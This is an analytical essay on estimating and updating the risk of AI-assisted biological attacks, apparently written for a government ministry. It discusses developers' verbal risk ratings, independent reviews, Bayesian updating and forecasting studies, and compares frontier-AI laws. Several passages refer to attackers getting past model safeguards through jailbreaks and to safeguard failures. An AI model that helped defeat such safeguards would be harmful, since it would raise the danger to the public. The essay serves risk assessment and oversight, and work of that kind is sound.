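Anthropic hasn't published probability ranges for its ratings "very low" and "low". In the main invented example, the safeguards' failures add 0.07 percentage points a year. Most people would call that probability very low, but with Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths, it means about 1,800 expected deaths a year, which few would call low. A reader can't tell from the word alone whether a rating refers to probability or expected harm.

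The range for novel weapons, 0.0005% to 0.2% per year, makes this worse. Anthropic anticipates damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. If this means 70 million deaths, the expected toll is between 350 and 140,000 deaths a year. These figures seem to describe the total risk, not only Claude's contribution. But it is hard to think of a decision about vaccines or model releases that should be the same at both ends of the range.

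Changes in a rating are just as hard to interpret. When the rating for known weapons went from "very low" to "low", the underlying estimate might have risen by a tenth or tenfold. The misalignment rating also went from "very low" to "low", but for a different reason. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain. Greater uncertainty can raise an average, as the ministry found when it multiplied wide ranges, so the change is defensible. But the rating now combines the size of the risk and the company's certainty about it in a single word.

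Developers have some honest reasons to describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it was difficult to set a precise target for the robustness of its safeguards, because the possibility of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons was uncertain and not yet empirically established. A company that published "0.07%" would suggest that it had measured the risk. It might also worry that the number would be quoted in a lawsuit or a headline, or would commit it to act if the next one were higher. These last concerns are a guess about motives, but any developer would feel them.

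The 0.40% in the main example is more precise than the evidence supports, because it depends on two percentages that nobody has measured. If safeguards stop between 50% and 99% of attackers, and between 5% and 50% have an open-weight alternative, the total could be anywhere from 0.20% to 0.83%, even with Righetti's figures held fixed. Developers can address this by publishing the range and the inputs. A reader who thinks safeguards stop only half of attackers can then recalculate the total, which a rating of "low" doesn't allow.

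A developer that wants to keep using verbal ratings could at least define them. If "very low" meant that its models add less than 0.01 percentage points a year and "low" meant 0.01 to 0.1, readers could have seen from the August restatement which threshold the estimate had crossed. Until developers define their ratings, the ministry should record them as written and make its own estimates from the evidence behind them. It shouldn't convert a rating to a number and attribute that number to the developer.

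### One developer's share of the risk

Each of Anthropic's biological ratings applies to both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Suppose that, in the invented example, two developers offer equally good protected models, and the same 8 attackers in 100 can get past the safeguards on either. If one developer withdrew its model, those attackers would use the other, so the marginal risk of each is zero. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, although the safeguards' failures together add 0.07 points.

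In Anthropic's absolute sense, every developer would have safeguards, so no attacker would have an unprotected alternative and AI would add 0.09 points. In the example, 20% of attackers do have one, and AI adds 0.25 points. The ministry needs this last figure, but it can't calculate it by adding up developers' reports, because each developer is answering a different question. Somebody outside the companies has to estimate what attackers could do with all the available models together.

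Marginal risk is still useful for some decisions, such as whether to release a model, where a developer reasonably wants to know what the release would change. But marginal risk used alone has the same weakness as comparing each model only with its predecessor. Anthropic reports on both quantities but uses one word for them, so readers cannot see how they differ.

### Current determinations and outside checks

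Anthropic's more recent decisions follow the pattern of the February report. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 as not having reached CB-2. OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology, which is roughly equivalent to CB-1.

If a model is at CB-1 or High, the ministry needs good evidence about its safeguards. If a model is judged not to reach CB-2, the ministry needs good evidence about its capability instead. Such a model may still help expert teams, since Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help the relevant attackers without crossing the reworded threshold.

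The outside reviewers who examined the Mythos 5.1 decision had only public evidence. They agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but objected to how much the decision depended on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main assessments, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A small panel can easily miss a minority view. If a third of qualified chemists would find the model's help alarming, there is a 30% chance that three chosen at random would all find it acceptable. With ten chemists, the chance is under 2%.

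They also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for an RNA design task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Running the test again with a larger budget would show whether more computing time raises the score. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

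The reviewers complained most strongly about outside access. Anthropic had given outside evaluators an early version of the model to check for other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but had not disclosed any such arrangement for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers wanted at least one outside assessor to see all the private data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions. They cited a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as a description of how this could work.

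METR's (2026) independent review of the February ratings covered only the section on automated research and development, so it neither supports nor undermines the biological ratings. Its findings are still a reason for caution about reports of this kind. METR agreed that the risk in that section was very low, but it relied on evidence beyond what Anthropic presented and would probably have disagreed without it. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of 16 employees, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

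The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report by the time it was published, and Zvi thinks it should next time. Anthropic did have Claude Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal records, and published the model's criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. This kind of check may catch omissions, but it is not independent because the model is Anthropic's own.

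Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information. In biology, the evaluators could start with the redacted parts of the February report, which include an entire route to misuse and details of how well the model keeps its abilities under known jailbreaks. The ministry needs both to replace its invented 90% figure.

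## Updating the estimate when evidence arrives or ages

If outside evaluators measured how many attackers a developer's safeguards stop, the invented ministry could put that figure directly into its formula, but most new evidence is less direct. A laboratory trial, for example, gives only partial evidence of how much AI helps novices, so the ministry has to decide how far the result should move its estimate. It can do this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities based on how likely each hypothesis seemed beforehand and how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

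### One update, step by step

Suppose the ministry tries the rule on a simpler model with new invented figures. It considers two hypotheses, that current AI models help novices a lot in the laboratory or that they help a little. The risk would be 0.6% a year if they help a lot and 0.2% if they help a little. The ministry gives each hypothesis a 50% chance, so its estimate is the average, 0.4% a year.

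A trial then finds no clear benefit from AI. The ministry judges that this result had a 20% chance of occurring if the help is large, because a small trial can miss a real effect, and an 80% chance if it is small. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, is therefore 1 to 4 for large help against small. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the help is large. The new estimate is 20% of 0.6% plus 80% of 0.2%, which is 0.28%.

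A ratio of 1 to 4 is realistic for a trial of this kind. Active Site's result was slightly weaker evidence than this against a doubling of the success rate, and stronger evidence against a tripling. A much larger trial could have moved the estimate further. If it missed large help only 2% of the time, the ratio would be 1 to 40 and the estimate would drop to about 0.21%.

An encouraging result would have had an 80% chance if the help was large and a 20% chance if it was small, and would have raised the estimate to 0.52%. Before the trial, the ministry thought the two results equally likely, and the average of 0.28% and 0.52% is 0.40%, the starting estimate. When updates are consistent, the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, always average to the starting one, which makes this a useful check. If officials would raise the estimate after an encouraging trial but explain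 away a disappointing one, their starting figure is too low or they are reading the evidence selectively.

### How evidence about old models loses weight

Developers then release new models, which the trial did not test. The ministry thinks that if the old models gave small help, there is a 25% chance that the new ones give large help. The probability of large help therefore rises from 20% to 40% (the original 20%, plus a quarter of the other 80%). This raises the estimate to 0.36%, reversing two thirds of the earlier reduction without a new trial.

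Part of that rise would have happened without the trial, because better models would also have raised the estimate of a ministry that had never seen it. Comparing the two estimates shows how much the trial still matters.

| Invented case | Estimate without the trial | Estimate with the trial | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the trial | 0.40% | 0.28% | 0.12 |
| One new generation of models | 0.45% | 0.36% | 0.09 |
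| Two new generations | 0.49% | 0.42% | 0.07 |
| Three new generations | 0.52% | 0.47% | 0.05 |

The trial loses a quarter of its effect on the estimate with each generation of models. Its result still holds for the models it tested, but fewer and fewer potential attackers rely on them. A ministry that kept quoting 0.28% would be assuming, without evidence, that the new models are no better.

The 25% is also a judgment, and the estimate is sensitive to it. After one generation, the estimate would be 0.31% if the ministry had chosen 10% and 0.44% if it had chosen 50%. The ministry should base this percentage on whatever it can observe quickly, such as whether newer models give more accurate laboratory advice, and revise it when the next trial measures how much has changed.

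Evidence ages at different speeds. A historical record of attacks stays useful for decades. A test of a safeguard may be out of date within weeks if the developer retrains the filter or someone finds a new way around it. Test scores for an open-weight model can also become outdated, even though the model never changes after release, because people can add better tools to it. For each piece of evidence, the ministry can record the date and what would make it outdated.

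### Forecasts made before the answer is known

In the example, the ministry chose its 20% and 80% figures after seeing the trial. An official who wanted a particular answer could have chosen figures that produced it. A conditional forecast prevents this because the forecaster records in advance what the estimate would be if a stated event occurred.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected forecasts of this kind from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then asked how that probability would change in 13 scenarios where AI reached a particular capability by early 2026, and in scenarios with added safeguards.

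| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts estimated that the safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, this assumes that frontier models are closed and protected against jailbreaks, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Today capable open-weight models exist and much of the screening is voluntary, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't describe current conditions. It is also based on the experts' opinions about the safeguards, not on measurements of them.

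Most respondents expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the researchers checked with SecureBio's help and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Those respondents were wrong by at least five years on a question about their own field. AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

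The ministry had good reasons to keep its estimate below 1.5%, even though that was the experts' stated view. Those who expected the breakthrough after 2030 may have pictured a world of extremely fast progress when the researchers asked them to imagine it by 2026. Their 1.5% would then reflect everything else they assumed about that world, and passing one test would not justify all of those assumptions.

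More direct evidence comes from Active Site's trial. Its novices used models including the o3 model that matched the virologists, and they got no clear benefit. Experts had associated that test result with a fivefold rise in risk, but in this case it did not come with much visible help for beginners. The model might still have helped trained people, whom the trial didn't cover.

The ministry can depart from a conditional forecast for reasons like these, as long as it writes them down. The forecast is useful because someone has to explain any departure from it. Without the recorded 1.5%, the experts could have watched o3 pass the test, decided the test had never been very important, and left their estimates alone without anyone noticing.

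### What forecasters did after the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second survey before Active Site released its results. It questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

Superforecasters were closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest, with 40%. Virologists also expected 30% of the internet-only group to succeed, but only 6.6% did. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for preferring generalists.

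These respondents also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was the same in the earlier study, even though AI had since met the condition that the earlier panel expected would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels were made up of different people, and some of the later respondents may have been counting on safeguards or unaware of the virology result. Still, the match suggests that one expert panel's conditional forecasts are a poor guide to what another panel will believe once the condition is met.

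Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their risk forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute also asked them to imagine that somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Success with AI in the imagined 2026 trial | Median forecast of outbreak risk in 2028 |
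|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, compared with 5% for the internet-only group | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the forecast risk. That is plausible because novices are only one source of the risk, which also includes accidents and state programmes.

### Whether so small a change was reasonable

The median fell by 0.1 percentage points, or a third, which is proportionally slightly more than the invented ministry's estimate fell after its trial. A modest fall is reasonable even though the respondents had overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold, because the AI group's trial was small and the forecast was for 2028, when people will have much better models.

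The answers about an imagined repeat support a modest change. They roughly fit a split in which 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% forecast are proportional to novices' success with AI, and the other 0.2 points come from everything else. Under that split, five times as much success would raise the forecast to 0.7%, and ten times as much would raise it to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that respondents gave. If respondents saw the risk this way, even proof that no novice could ever succeed would have lowered their forecast only to 0.2%.

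The starting estimate is harder to defend. Before the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. For a repeat in which 25% succeeded, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. The two cases aren't identical, since respondents had also expected more of the internet-only group to succeed. But if they had applied the same reasoning to their own expectations, they would have started much nearer to 0.7%, and the trial would have lowered their estimate sharply. So 0.2% may be a reasonable final estimate, reached from a starting one that was too low for what respondents then believed.

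It is also unclear how much of the fall the trial caused, because respondents saw one another's forecasts along with the results, and some may have moved towards the group. The institute's starting median is slightly uncertain too, since its text gives 0.3% for all 77 respondents while a footnote implies 0.2%. With figures this small, the choice of which respondents to count could matter as much as the trial.

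After learning the results, the median respondent expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily move the result in a group of 77 people by three points, so two identical trials might differ by more than these respondents do. That much agreement after one noisy result looks excessive, particularly when newer models already give better laboratory advice.

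### Scheduled reviews and trigger events

The ministry can do a short review every three months and a full one each year. Certain events should also prompt it to review the estimate again between these dates. The deadlines here are invented.

| Trigger | What to re-estimate first | First look within |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a new class of model | Chance of success, and the weight of trials that used older models | Two weeks |
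| An open-weight model catches up with a protected one | Share of attackers with an unprotected alternative | Two weeks |
| A safeguard fails, or a route turns out to have none | Share of attackers that safeguards stop, now and in the past | One week |
| An attack, a foiled plot or a serious accident | Attempts or accidents per year | Two days |
| A major economy makes DNA screening compulsory | Chance of success | One month |

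Each trigger needs a definition that two officials would apply the same way. Otherwise, officials will argue about whether a review is due instead of carrying it out. For example, "a new class of model" could mean a model that beats the previous best by a set margin on the ministry's chosen tests, or the first that can operate laboratory equipment.

The last trigger in the table would probably lower the estimate. If every trigger pointed to higher risk, the ministry would promptly examine reasons to raise the estimate but leave reasons to lower it until the annual review, so the published estimate would be too high for most of the year.

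Scheduled reviews are still necessary because some changes are too gradual to trigger an unscheduled one. Laboratory equipment gets cheaper, for example, and people get better at using AI. When a review changes nothing, the ministry should publish "reviewed, no change" with the date, so that readers can tell a figure officials have just confirmed from one nobody has looked at for a year.

### A change log that separates new risk from new knowledge

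A figure can change because the world changed, because the ministry learned something, or because the ministry had made a mistake. The ministry should record the reason in a dated log. Suppose that in November it learns that AI access had failed for some of the trial's participants. The trial was therefore less likely to detect a large benefit from AI than everyone had thought, so the ministry changes the likelihood ratio from 1:4 to 1:2.

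| Date | Event | Estimate published then | Estimate as restated in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | First estimate | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| June | Disappointing trial | 0.28% | 0.33% |
| September | New models | 0.36% | 0.40% |

The headline figure rose from 0.36% to 0.40% in November because the ministry found that it had been underestimating the risk since June. Without the log, a reader might conclude that the danger had just increased. Anthropic made the same kind of correction when it raised its February rating after discovering that some traffic had gone unfiltered.

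The ministry should keep the original column as well. If it overwrote the old figures, nobody could later tell how often it had been wrong or in which direction. Each entry also needs the name of the person who approved the change and the likelihood ratio or new input, so that someone else can rerun the calculation.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

The trial produced several publications. Active Site described the results, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported how forecasters reacted to them. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* both present the same researcher's reflections. An official who read these separately could easily mistake them for four separate reasons to lower the estimate.

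Suppose the ministry has already lowered its figure from 0.40% to 0.28% because of the trial. It then reads that forecasters have become less worried and applies the 1 to 4 ratio a second time. The odds of large help fall to 1 to 16 and the estimate to 0.22%, although the forecasters were reacting to the same trial and there is no new information about AI.

The weight of the second report depends on how much more probable it would be under one hypothesis than under the other, for someone who already knows about the first report. Once the ministry knows the trial's result, the forecasters' reaction is about as likely whether AI's help is large or small, so the ratio is close to 1 to 1 and the estimate should stay at 0.28%. The forecasters' reasons might contain something the ministry had missed, which would justify a further small change. To make overlap between reports easier to check, each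 log entry can name the underlying data, and the ministry can group entries that share it.

### Scoring nearer questions

Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to show whether 0.28% or 0.40% was the better estimate. The ministry can instead ask its forecasters questions that will have clear answers within a year or two and that bear on numbers in its model. For example, it could ask what share of novices will succeed in the next laboratory trial, or whether an open-weight model will reach a given virology score by December.

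For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that an open-weight model will reach the score in time, another gives 30%, and the model does reach it. The first scores 0.04 and the second 0.49. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One question proves little, but averages over several dozen would start to show whose forecasts deserve more weight.

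The institute used a similar method for forecasts of quantities. It ranked respondents on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat lower than the whole group's. This is a mild reason to prefer a lower figure. But all 12 questions concerned one trial, so a forecaster who happened to be pessimistic about novices would have done well on most of them. Skill at predicting trials may also not carry over to predicting attacks.

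Scores are more useful for finding a shared bias. The experts in the 2025 study expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, while the respondents in the follow-up greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in a laboratory. Adjusting all forecasts for "underestimating AI" would have made the second set worse, so the ministry should score questions about tests separately from questions about physical work.

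### What laws and codes require

Some developers now have a duty to reassess their models. In the EU, developers can comply with part of the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* contains the code's provisions for the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

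| Duty | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the company's safety framework | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Assess or report on a model | Before release, after material changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Summarise assessments when releasing a new or substantially modified model | Same as California |
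| Report on risks from internal use | As part of the model's report | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| Report a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 10 days for a death | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

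The EU code comes closest to requiring a standing estimate. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, after a serious incident or near miss, or when new developments suggest that their tests no longer reflect the real world. Each update needs a dated changelog that explains what changed and why.

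However, a developer can comply with the code by giving a word such as "moderate" as its estimate, without publishing or even calculating a probability. A developer can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed. That exception is too broad for misuse risk, because the risk from an unchanged model can rise when attackers find a better jailbreak. The duty to update after new developments should cover many such cases, but only if the developer notices them.

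California's and New York's laws mainly require disclosure. They define a catastrophic risk partly as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which is weaker than requiring a new assessment each time. Neither law sets a date for reassessing an unmodified model already on the market.

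Developers must say in their frameworks what would prompt an update, and both states require large developers to follow what they have written. A company that put the ministry's triggers into its framework would therefore be legally required to act on them, but it would have much less to comply with if it wrote vaguer ones.

The states' incident rules would also miss some events that matter to an estimate. If a developer discovered that a biological filter had been off for months but found no resulting harm, the gap alone would not meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the EU code, however, a material drop in a safeguard's effectiveness is a reason to reassess the company's framework.

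Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first in the United States to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors. The yearly audit checks whether a developer has complied with its obligations, so a developer that followed its own procedures could pass with a poor estimate of the risk.

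The EU code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution. If the EU's AI Office kept these forecasts and scored them against what happened, it would learn which developers tend to be surprised by their own models. The ministry could then give less weight to those developers' assurances that a dangerous capability is still years away.
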